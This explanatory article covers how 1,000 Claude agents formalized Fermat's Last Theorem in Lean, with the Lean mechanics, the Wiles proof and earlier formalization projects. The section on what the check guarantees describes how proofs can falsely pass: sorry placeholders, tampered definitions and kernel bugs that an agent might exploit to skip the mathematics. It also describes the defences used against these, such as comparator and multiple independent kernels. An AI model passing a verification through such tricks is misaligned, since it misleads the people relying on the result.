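# The Formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 Claude Fable 5.2 Agents

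## What was announced, and what a computer-checked proof is

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 AI agents, all running an early version of its language model Claude Fable 5.2, had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of what it calls a toy experiment, gives the run time as 28.7 hours. Press coverage of the model's launch, such as Imperatrice's *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (2026), rounded this to 30 hours and pointed out that the proof was not new. Andrew Wiles had published the first proof in 1995, and dozens of Claude agents had already written a complete formal proof in Lean over eleven days in August 2026.

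An agent here is a running copy of a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps. For example, it writes a file, runs a program on it, reads the error message and tries again. The harness is the software around the model that gives the agents their tools, instructions and any records they share. Anthropic measures the agents' work in output tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model writes. The August run used roughly six billion output tokens.

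### The theorem up to 1995

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim around 1637 in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, adding that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too narrow to hold. Nobody has found that proof, and mathematicians now believe it was wrong. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 account of the August run that a prize of 100,000 gold marks, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year.

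Wiles presented what he believed was a proof in three lectures in June 1993. About two months into a close review by several mathematicians, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year on the repair, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would close the gap. The corrected proof, published in May 1995, is 129 pages long. Bailey notes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that it also relies on many earlier published results and took months to verify.

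Formalization means rewriting such a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify it. The rewriting is the laborious part, because a proof for human readers skips whatever they can fill in, while Lean requires every step, however trivial. Someone working in Lean can also cite only results that have already been formalized, which are a tiny fraction of the published mathematics other authors can cite.

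### How Lean works

Most programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 is an integer, a name is text, and the compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes an integer. Lean also uses types for mathematical reasoning. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has that type. If Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement is a type with no terms, so no code can prove it.

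Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The author chooses the name that follows the word `theorem`. The statement, 2 + 2 = 4, is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof here is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which is Lean's proof that a thing equals itself. It works because Lean computes 2 + 2 and gets 4, so both sides are the same number. If the 4 were replaced with a 5, the file would not compile.

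Longer arguments become functions. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a proof of "for every n, such-and-such holds" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof for that n. A second small theorem shows the pattern:

```lean
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`Prop` is Lean's name for the type of all statements, and `∧` means "and". The theorem is a function that takes two statements and a proof `h` that both hold. Such a proof is a pair, so the function returns it in reverse order.

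People and AI agents rarely write a long proof as a raw term. They mostly write tactics, commands that construct the term for them. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of course notes, proves 2 + 2 = 4 with the tactic `decide`, which produces a very short term and leaves the calculation until the proof is checked. The tactic `simp` tends to build long, explicit chains of steps instead.

The same small program, called the kernel, checks the term no matter what produced it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on how the kernel works, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them for correctness. Under this design, the kernel is nearly the only part that has to be trusted. If a tactic has a bug or an agent writes nonsense, the worst that should happen is that the kernel rejects the result.

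### Fermat's Last Theorem in one line

Lean projects build on Mathlib, a community library of formalized definitions and theorems. Mathlib contains a definition of the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem under the name `FermatLastTheorem`, which it had no need to prove in order to define. A would-be prover can therefore begin with a single line, as on Lean's problem page *Fermat's Last Theorem*:

```lean
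theorem fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. With Mathlib's abbreviations written out, the statement after the colon comes to this:

```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every", so the line opens with "for every n that is at least 3". Lean infers from the context that n is a natural number. The colon before `ℕ` marks a, b and c as natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. Each arrow `→` means "implies", so `a ≠ 0 →` means "if a is not zero, then". The symbol `^` means "to the power of". The full line means that if n is at least 3 and none of a, b and c is zero, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

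Lean treats "x ≠ y" as shorthand for "x = y implies a contradiction". A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is therefore a function that takes an exponent n, three numbers a, b and c, proofs that they meet the conditions, and a supposed proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and returns a contradiction.

The theorem is false without the three conditions about zero. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who directs the human-led effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a version without them in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It looks right, but a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well formed, and an error will appear only when somebody tries to prove it.

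The theorem can be stated correctly in other ways. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the final theorem of the August run, which requires a, b and c to be greater than 0. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a file from Buzzard's project, uses the positive integers and n > 2, and deduces that form from Mathlib's. The number system matters, because the same statement would be false over the real numbers, where 1³ + 1³ equals the cube of the cube root of 2. It also fails for polynomials, according to Mathlib's documentation.

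### Axioms and unfinished proofs

Every proof rests on something unproved. Mathlib rests on three axioms beyond the built-in rules of Lean's logic:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as equal once they have been grouped into classes, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one. It is Lean's form of the axiom of choice.

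The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, calls all three standard and benign. Logicians know fairly precisely how strong these assumptions are. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recount earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when a certain extension of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is too. The extension adds an axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" (infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist). Bresolin and Mamino go further and show that Lean and the extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a class that includes Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who accepts the extended theory therefore has no reason to reject Lean's logic here, but this result alone does not provide a proof in plain ZFC.

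Anyone can add a further axiom to a Lean file, and `sorry` does so automatically. This lets people write the later steps of a long argument before proving the earlier ones, but it can also make an unfinished proof look complete. Lean's editor puts a double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof uses a lemma from elsewhere that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the lemmas beneath it, and any unfinished proof among them shows up as `sorryAx`. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gaps or added assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports those three axioms and no `sorry` for the proof from the August run.

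### What the check guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms is clean, the proof establishes the statement as written. The kernel can't check whether the statement means what people think it means. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the difference with seven tiny Lean files, all of which build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appears to prove that 1 is prime, and the last is genuine. Listing the axioms exposes two of the fakes. Another bypasses the kernel during the build, and running the stored proof through the kernel again catches it. The remaining three tamper with definitions or types and pass every automated kernel check, including one by a separately written kernel. Only a person reading the statement and the definitions behind it will notice the problem in those three.

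Such tricks are a practical concern when machines write the code. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking these with a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. The person can still get the trusted statement wrong, as in Buzzard's example with the zeros.

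The kernel is software and can have bugs, so the claim on Lean's home page that it "guarantees absolute correctness" is a little strong. In August 2026, the month of the first complete formalization, Lean's developers published two postmortems on soundness bugs, errors that could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding these bugs. Lean 4.35 therefore comes with four additional kernels, so users can recheck a proof with several programs. Claude models wrote one of them, under heavy human supervision, along with a formal proof that whatever its checking algorithm accepts has a model in set theory. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the worry was that a kernel bug could let an agent skip the mathematics and still pass, not that the theorem might be false. Agreement between independently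 written kernels makes such a false pass much less likely.

### Why the last line is enough

The proof from the August run contains about 13 million lines of Lean. Once the checks have passed, a reader needs to read only a small fraction of them to know whether it proves Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mistaken definition can do damage only if the final statement uses it. Suppose an agent defined "modular form", a central notion of Wiles's argument, in a way no textbook would recognize. Any lemma about these objects would still need a proof that the kernel accepts. If the lemma is false, no such proof exists, so the argument can't rely on it. If it is true, later steps may use it, and whatever they derive about whole numbers is correct, even though the route differs from the one in the literature. The reader therefore has to inspect only the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which uses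 natural numbers, addition, powers and comparison. Their definitions come from Lean and Mathlib, where human experts have checked them.

Few famous theorems are this easy to state in Lean. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Lean code released with a paper may also not state the paper's main theorem. This is true of around 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had not said that the code stated the main theorem.

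The shortcut works only for the final theorem. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the proof has to read that result's statement and every definition it depends on. Asher used AI agents to compare selected intermediate results of the August proof with the papers they are based on. The agents found no mathematical errors, but some of the Lean versions cover only the special case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and others use different definitions from the papers.

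## The 1995 proof that the agents formalized

Anthropic reports that the agents of the August run followed the argument of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, as presented in a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature, lists the exposition at 154 pages. The proof is by contradiction. It uses a supposed solution of Fermat's equation to build a curve, which would have to match a certain function of a complex variable. A short calculation then shows that no such function exists. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that the curve would have to match such a function.

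### From a solution to a curve

It is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for odd prime exponents. If n = kp for an odd prime p, then aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is the same equation as (aᵏ)ᵖ + (bᵏ)ᵖ = (cᵏ)ᵖ, so a solution for n gives a solution for p. If n has no odd prime factor, it is a power of 2. Since n is at least 3, it is a multiple of 4, and the same rewriting gives a solution for exponent 4. Fermat proved the theorem for exponent 4 and Euler proved it for exponent 3, which leaves the primes from 5 upwards.

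Buzzard and Taylor (2024), in *A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, tidy up the solution before using it. They divide out common factors, allow negative numbers, and swap the three numbers around until b is even and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Then they write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

This is an elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions of an equation y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots, plus one extra point "at infinity". Number theorists call it the Frey curve because Gerhard Frey observed in 1985 that a widely believed conjecture should rule it out. Yves Hellegouarch had studied such curves earlier.

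The reason is its discriminant, a number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates. For a cubic with leading coefficient 1, the discriminant is 16 times the square of the product of the differences between the roots. The roots are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ, so their differences, up to sign, are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ. The last equals cᵖ because a, b and c solve Fermat's equation, so the discriminant is 16(abc)²ᵖ.

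Substituting x = 4X and y = 8Y + 4X and dividing by 64 reduces the discriminant by a factor of 2¹². The coefficients are still whole numbers because of the tidying. No change of variables that keeps them whole reduces the discriminant further, so the minimal discriminant is 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ. Apart from the power of 2, this is a perfect 2p-th power, which is very strange for an elliptic curve.

### The symmetries of the points of order p

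The points of an elliptic curve can be added. The point at infinity acts as zero, and three points on a straight line add up to zero. For a prime p, there are p² points whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients) and which give zero when p copies of the same point are added together. These points form a two-dimensional vector space over the integers modulo p.

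Algebraic numbers have symmetries, which are rearrangements that respect addition and multiplication. Complex conjugation is one, and another swaps √2 with −√2. Each symmetry rearranges the p² points in a way described by a 2×2 matrix with entries modulo p. The rule that assigns a matrix to each symmetry is the curve's mod p Galois representation. Much of the proof concerns this representation rather than the curve itself.

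A representation can be ramified or unramified at a prime r. In the number system a + bi, where a and b are integers, the prime 5 splits into two different factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). The prime 2 ramifies because it has a repeated factor: it equals (1 + i)² up to a unit. The mod p representation is unramified at r if r has no repeated factor in the number system that the coordinates of the p² points generate.

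Primes that do not divide abc do not ramify, except possibly p. Odd primes that do divide abc would normally ramify, but the curve's unusual discriminant prevents this for those other than p. Let r be such a prime, and let m be its exponent in abc. John Tate showed how to describe such a curve over the r-adic numbers, an extension of the rationals in which high powers of r count as small. After a harmless adjustment, the curve's points are the nonzero numbers under multiplication, with all powers of one fixed number t counted as 1. The exponent of r in t equals its exponent in the minimal discriminant, which is 2pm.

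In this description, a point of order p is a number whose p-th power is a power of t, so its coordinates come from p-th roots of 1 and a p-th root of t. The number t has the form r²ᵖᵐu, where r does not divide u. Because p divides the exponent of r, a p-th root of t is r²ᵐ times a p-th root of u. Taking p-th roots of u or of 1 causes no ramification at r. For example, if p = 5 and 3 divides abc once, then t = 3¹⁰u, and its fifth root is 3² times a fifth root of u. If the exponent were 7 instead, a fifth root of 9 would remain, and 3 would ramify.

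So the representation is unramified at every odd prime other than p. At p, the same divisibility makes the representation "finite flat", a technical substitute for unramified, which means that it behaves there as if the curve had not degenerated. The divisibility fails only at 2, where the exponent in the discriminant is 2p times the exponent of 2 in abc, minus 8. Since p is an odd prime, it divides the first term but not 8, so it does not divide the exponent.

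### Mazur's theorem

The later steps need the representation to be irreducible, meaning that no line in the grid (a subgroup of order p) stays in place under all the symmetries. Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s that an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has at most 16 rational points of finite order. Buzzard and Taylor deduce irreducibility from this.

Suppose some line did stay in place. The symmetries would then act by simple multiplication on the line and on the quotient of the grid by the line. Since the Frey curve ramifies so little, at least one of these two actions is unramified at every prime. By a theorem of Minkowski, an action unramified everywhere is trivial, so either the Frey curve or its quotient by the line has a rational point of order p. Both curves also have three rational points of order 2, which for the Frey curve come from the roots 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. Together with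 the point of order p, these generate at least 4p rational points of finite order. Since p is at least 5, there are at least 20 such points, which exceeds Mazur's limit of 16.

In his blog post on the August run, Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that the agents developed Mazur's work only far enough to handle p ≥ 17, since an earlier formalization had dealt with smaller exponents.

### Modular forms

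The functions that the curve has to match are modular forms. A modular form of weight 2 and level N is a smooth function f on the upper half of the complex plane that satisfies

f((sτ + t)/(uτ + v)) = (uτ + v)² f(τ)

for all whole numbers s, t, u, v with sv − tu = 1 and u divisible by N, together with a condition on its growth. Taking s = t = v = 1 and u = 0 gives f(τ + 1) = f(τ), so f repeats and can be written as a power series in q = e^(2πiτ). A cusp form is a modular form that vanishes at the "cusps", a few boundary points of the half-plane. In particular, its series has no constant term.

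An example shows what it means for a curve and a form to match. The infinite product

q(1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² ⋯ × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)² ⋯

is a cusp form of weight 2 and level 11. Multiplied out, it begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵. Now take the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x² and count its solutions modulo small primes. There are four solutions modulo 2, four modulo 3 and four modulo 5. Subtracting each count from its prime gives −2, −1 and 1, which are the coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵. The agreement continues for every prime.

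In Sutherland's lecture notes, an elliptic curve is modular if the series built from such counts is a modular form of weight 2. The form's level N is the curve's conductor, which for a semistable curve is the product of the primes at which the curve degenerates. A curve is semistable if no prime makes it degenerate in the worst way, which for an odd prime means that all three roots become equal modulo that prime. The Frey curve is semistable, so its level is the product of the distinct primes that divide abc.

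Frey had in mind the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It grew out of work by Shimura and Taniyama in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) proved the conjecture for semistable curves, which is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Modularity, starting from the prime 3

Wiles worked with representations because modular forms have them too. By a theorem of Eichler and Shimura, a suitable cusp form of weight 2 has a Galois representation that determines its coefficients. A mod p representation is modular if it agrees modulo p with the representation of some modular form. This is much weaker than an exact match, and Wiles's strategy was to prove the weaker agreement at one prime and then strengthen it to an exact match.

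The prime was 3. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved that certain representations by complex 2×2 matrices come from modular forms of weight 1. The matrices in the image must form a finite group that is solvable, which roughly means that one can assemble it from commutative groups. There are 48 invertible 2×2 matrices modulo 3. If multiples of the same matrix count as one, they form the group of all permutations of four objects, which is solvable. Modulo 5 the corresponding group is that of all permutations of five objects, which is not. (The same difference explains why there is a general formula for the roots of a quartic equation but none for a quintic.)

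To apply the theorem, Wiles replaced the matrices modulo 3 with complex matrices that have the same structure. The theorem then gave him a form of weight 1. He multiplied it by another form of weight 1 whose series is 1 plus multiples of 3, which raised the weight to 2 and left the coefficients unchanged modulo 3. So the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve is modular whenever it is irreducible.

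The strengthening takes up most of Wiles's paper. The curve's points of order 9, 27 and higher powers of 3 give matrices modulo 9, 27 and so on, which together form a lift of the mod 3 representation. That representation also has many lifts unrelated to the curve. Wiles proved that every lift meeting certain natural conditions, including the curve's, comes from a modular form.

He turned this into a comparison of two rings (systems with addition and multiplication). The deformation ring R, which Mazur introduced, describes all the lifts that meet the conditions. The Hecke ring T describes those that come from modular forms. Because T's lifts are among those R describes, there is a map from R onto T. If this map is also one-to-one, then R = T and every lift that meets the conditions is modular.

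Proving R = T directly is hard because both rings are rigid and there is little to compare. Taylor and Wiles loosened them by allowing ramification at extra primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes. They chose k such primes, each leaving remainder 1 on division by 3ⁿ, for larger and larger n. *Deformation Theory of Galois Representations and the Taylor–Wiles Method* (2025) separates what these primes do on each side:

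- On the modular side, the nonzero remainders modulo such a prime have a cyclic quotient group of order 3ⁿ. The enlarged Hecke ring therefore contains k independent copies of a cyclic group that grows with n. In the limit these become k free variables.
- On the Galois side, Taylor and Wiles picked the primes so that k generators always suffice for the enlarged deformation ring, however large n becomes.

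In the limit there is a map from a ring with at most k variables onto a ring with k independent ones. Any relation among the variables of the first ring would lower its dimension, so it could no longer map onto the second. So there are no relations, and the two limiting rings are equal. Setting the extra variables to zero removes the extra primes and gives R = T. The rings for different n involve different primes and do not fit together naturally, so the limit has to be patched together from finite pieces. *Criteria For Complete Intersections* isolates the purely algebraic statement behind this step and credits an improvement to Gerd Faltings.

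The argument applies first to the minimal case, in which the lifts ramify as little as possible. In the spring of 1991, Wiles had found a way to get from this case to the general one, using two numerical invariants that test whether a map between such rings is an isomorphism. The auxiliary primes, an approach that had been discarded, closed the gap in 1994. *Reciprocity in the Langlands program since Fermat's Last Theorem*, a 2021 survey, ranks the method as still the most successful technique for connecting Galois representations with modular forms.

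### The switch between 3 and 5

This argument assumes that the mod 3 representation is irreducible, but for some semistable curves it is not. In those cases, Wiles used the prime 5. If the mod 3 and mod 5 representations of a semistable curve E were both reducible, E would correspond to a rational point on X₀(15), a curve whose points represent elliptic curves with a chosen cyclic subgroup of order 15. Only four rational points on X₀(15) represent elliptic curves, and none of these elliptic curves is semistable. So if the mod 3 representation of E is reducible, its mod 5 representation is irreducible.

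Langlands–Tunnell does not apply at 5, however, so Wiles needed another way to show that the mod 5 representation is modular. He looked for a second elliptic curve E′ with the same mod 5 representation as E. The candidates correspond to rational points on a space of genus 0 (the genus of a surface is its number of holes). E itself gives one such point, which implies that there are infinitely many. Using a theorem of Hilbert's, Wiles could choose a point for which the mod 3 representation of E′ is irreducible, while keeping E′ well behaved at 5.

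The argument at 3 then shows that E′ is modular, so the mod 5 representation it shares with E is modular too. Applying the lifting theorem again, at 5, shows that E is modular. Wiles found this trick in May 1993 while reading a paper by Mazur, and it completed the version of the proof he presented that June.

### Ribet's theorem and the level 2

The Frey curve is semistable and therefore modular, so its mod p representation comes from a cusp form whose level is the product of the primes dividing abc. This does not yet give a contradiction, because many cusp forms exist at large levels.

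In 1986 Ken Ribet proved a conjecture of Jean-Pierre Serre that makes it possible to lower the level. Suppose an irreducible mod p representation comes from a form of weight 2 and level N, and a prime r divides N exactly once. If the representation is unramified at r, or finite flat if r = p, then it also comes from a form of weight 2 and level N/r. The new form agrees with the old one only modulo p, at all but finitely many primes, but this is enough for the proof.

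The Frey curve's representation is unramified at every odd prime except p and finite flat at p, because p divides the exponent of every odd prime in the discriminant. Ribet's theorem therefore removes the odd primes from the level one by one. It cannot remove 2, so the representation must come from a nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2.

### Why no such form exists

If f is a cusp form of weight 2, f(τ)dτ does not change under the substitutions in the definition, because replacing τ by (sτ + t)/(uτ + v) multiplies f by (uτ + v)² and divides dτ by the same factor. Gluing together all the points τ that these substitutions relate therefore gives a surface on which f(τ)dτ is a differential. Adding the cusps closes the surface and gives the modular curve X₀(N). The differential has no poles, since f vanishes at the cusps. On a closed surface, the differentials without poles form a space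 whose dimension is the genus, so if X₀(2) has genus 0, all cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2 are zero.

The genus can be worked out by hand. A point of X₀(2) other than a cusp is an elliptic curve with a chosen point of order 2. Elliptic curves over the complex numbers, without any choice, correspond to the points of a sphere with one point missing, the cusp. Each curve has three points of order 2, so X₀(2) lies over the sphere in three sheets. The sheets meet in three places:

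- The curve y² = x³ − x has a symmetry that sends x to −x. It swaps the roots 1 and −1 and fixes 0, so two sheets meet.
- The curve y² = x³ − 1 has a symmetry that multiplies x by a cube root of 1. It permutes all three roots in a cycle, so all three sheets meet.
- Over the cusp, two sheets meet.

A sphere has Euler characteristic 2, so three separate spheres have 6. Each point where two sheets meet lowers the total by 1, and the point where all three meet lowers it by 2, so X₀(2) has Euler characteristic 6 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 2. A surface of genus g has Euler characteristic 2 − 2g, so g = 0 and X₀(2) is a sphere.

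On a sphere with coordinate z, a differential without poles has the form h(z)dz, where h is smooth everywhere and shrinks to zero at infinity. By Liouville's theorem, h is zero. So there is no nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2, which means there is no Frey curve and therefore no solution of Fermat's equation.

### What made the proof hard to formalize

Wiles calls this last step "a simple inspection", but it was harder in Lean. Buzzard and Taylor pointed out in 2024 that Mathlib lacked the complex analysis needed to prove even that spaces of modular forms have finite dimension.

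The larger problem was the earlier work that Wiles could simply cite. Mazur's 1977 paper is 154 pages long, and Ribet's published proof is another 46. Ribet's argument compares modular curves with a second family of curves built from quaternion algebras, so the agents first had to construct both families in Lean. In their shared plan, they estimated this step at months of work. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem depends on Langlands's theory of base change, which is as much analysis as number theory. In his Xena post, Buzzard estimates that the literature behind the proof runs to thousands of pages. The agents reduced the work by proving only the special cases they needed.

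### The modern route

A newer proof, associated with Chandrashekhar Khare and Taylor, avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem, and the Imperial project chose this one. Like the 1995 proof, it begins with the Frey curve and uses Mazur's theorem to show that the mod p representation is irreducible, but it then works with this representation directly instead of switching to the prime 3. An auxiliary elliptic curve and a more general lifting theorem show that the representation becomes modular over some larger number field. A method of Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger then lifts it to a family of representations, one for each prime. The member of the family at 3 ramifies so little that, by an argument of Jean-Marc Fontaine's, its reduction modulo 3 must be reducible. The 3-adic representation is therefore reducible too, which contradicts the irreducibility of the mod p representation.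 The lifting theorem must work over larger number fields and with more general modular forms, which offsets some of the work saved by avoiding the other two theorems. The project's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* lists Langlands's base change theorem and Mazur's theorem among the results it initially assumes.

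## Formalization by people and by machines before August 2026

The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing Wiles's proof around 2005, in a national research agenda for information technology. In January 2022 Freek Wiedijk, who studies proof assistants at Radboud University, called the project one of the grand challenges of formalization and asked a mailing list for advice on how to begin. He wanted to formalize the definitions and main statements first, as a road map, and leave the proofs for later. Chiari (2022) quoted this plan in a reply, *Towards formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

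Wiedijk also maintains *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a web page that tracks which theorems on a list of 100 well-known ones have been formalized. Someone else compiled the list in 1999, and Wiedijk calls the selection rather arbitrary. Most of the theorems are undergraduate or master's material, such as the irrationality of √2. By September 2022, all had formal proofs except Fermat's Last Theorem and the isoperimetric theorem (among closed curves of a given length, the circle encloses the largest area). In *Formalising Fermat*, a talk from that month, Buzzard (2022) suggested that Fermat's Last Theorem was on the list either as a joke or because whoever proposed it knew nothing about the proof. He guessed that it takes a couple of orders of magnitude more mathematics than the other 99 put together. By May 2024, it was the only theorem on the list without a formal proof.

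The Liquid Tensor Experiment gives an idea of how fast people could formalize mathematics. In July 2022, Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and others finished formalizing a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that Dustin Clausen and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze had proved in 2019. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes the project as roughly eighteen months of sustained community effort. The project produced 85,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib, or a little under 5,000 lines a month.

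Earlier landmark formalizations, such as those of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, involved long proofs about simple objects like graphs and spheres. Liquid vector spaces are complicated, and mathematicians had managed to work with them in Lean. Buzzard concluded that it should be possible to formalize Wiles's proof, "or at least to start". He expected that within five years people could reduce the theorem to several very hard statements about twentieth-century mathematics.

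### Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes

One part of the theorem was already within reach, because Ernst Kummer had proved it in 1847 with much simpler tools. Kummer's proof begins with a factorization:

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) ⋯ (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y)

Here p is an odd prime and ζ is a complex p-th root of 1 other than 1 itself. The factors belong to ℤ[ζ], the number system made up of all sums of whole-number multiples of powers of ζ. Suppose that xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ, that x, y and z have no common factor, and that p divides none of them. Then any two of the factors on the right have no common factors except units (numbers whose reciprocals are also in ℤ[ζ]), and the product of all the factors is a p-th power. If numbers in ℤ[ζ] had unique factorizations into primes, each factor would be a p-th power times a unit. Kummer could derive a contradiction from this.

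Unique factorization fails in ℤ[ζ] for every prime p ≥ 23. The class number of ℤ[ζ] measures how badly it fails, and is 1 when factorization is unique. A prime p is regular if it does not divide this class number. For p = 23 the class number is 3, so 23 is regular even though factorization is not unique.

The argument still works if p is regular. Ideals in ℤ[ζ] factorize uniquely, so each factor generates the p-th power of some ideal. Ideals fall into classes, which form a group whose size is the class number. Since a regular prime p does not divide the class number, the only class whose p-th power is trivial is the trivial class. The ideal is therefore generated by a single number, and the factor is that number's p-th power times a unit.

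The smallest irregular prime is 37, and the only others below 100 are 59 and 67. Number theorists expect about 60% of primes to be regular, but nobody has proved that infinitely many are.

In *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* (2023), Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and colleagues formalized the case in which p divides none of x, y and z. They finished in October 2022, a little less than a year after starting. In the paper, they called a formalization of Wiles's proof "currently out of reach".

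The remaining case, in which p divides one of the three numbers, depends on Kummer's lemma: if p is regular and a unit of ℤ[ζ] is congruent to an ordinary integer modulo p, the unit is the p-th power of another unit. Modern proofs often use class field theory, a large body of early twentieth-century number theory that Mathlib lacked. In *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2024) avoided it by using a series of theorems from a nineteenth-century treatise by David Hilbert, most of which were new to them. The complete project has about 10,000 lines. The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* published the paper in July 2025.

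The team had to prove separately that particular primes are regular. Kummer also found a test for this that is easy on paper, using the numerators of a standard sequence of fractions called the Bernoulli numbers. For example, 37 is irregular because it divides the numerator of the 32nd Bernoulli number. The team had not formalized this test, so they worked with class numbers directly, which gets much harder as the prime grows. They proved that 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are regular. These are all the odd primes below 17, so the agents of the August run needed Mazur's work only for exponents from 17 upwards.

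The project also showed how much of the work goes into definitions. After the team moved their code from Lean 3 to Lean 4, it ran so slowly that they could hardly continue. The cause was Mathlib's definition of the ring of integers of a number field, the general notion of which ℤ[ζ] is an example. The definition made Lean search repeatedly for a way to multiply an element of the ring by any element of the field and stay inside the ring. No such operation exists, and each search took a long time to fail. Nobody had noticed the problem until someone tried to prove a hard theorem with the definition. A small change to the definition fixed it and sped up many of Mathlib's own files.

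### The Imperial project

Buzzard, who was a doctoral student of Taylor's when Wiles announced the proof, had talked about formalizing it in Lean since 2017. In 2023 he applied for a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. In his Xena post on the August run, he put the grant at £1 million over five years. In *Formalizing Fermat*, a talk abstract from June 2025, he wrote that the project had been running for just over eight months (Buzzard 2025), so the funding covers about October 2024 to September 2029.

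Buzzard promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, not to produce a complete formal proof. In his April talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) explains that formalization projects up to 2023 had covered at most a few hundred pages of mathematics, while a full proof of the theorem runs to 2,000 or 3,000. The reduction is roughly like formalizing the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles but not their references, except that the project follows the modern route.

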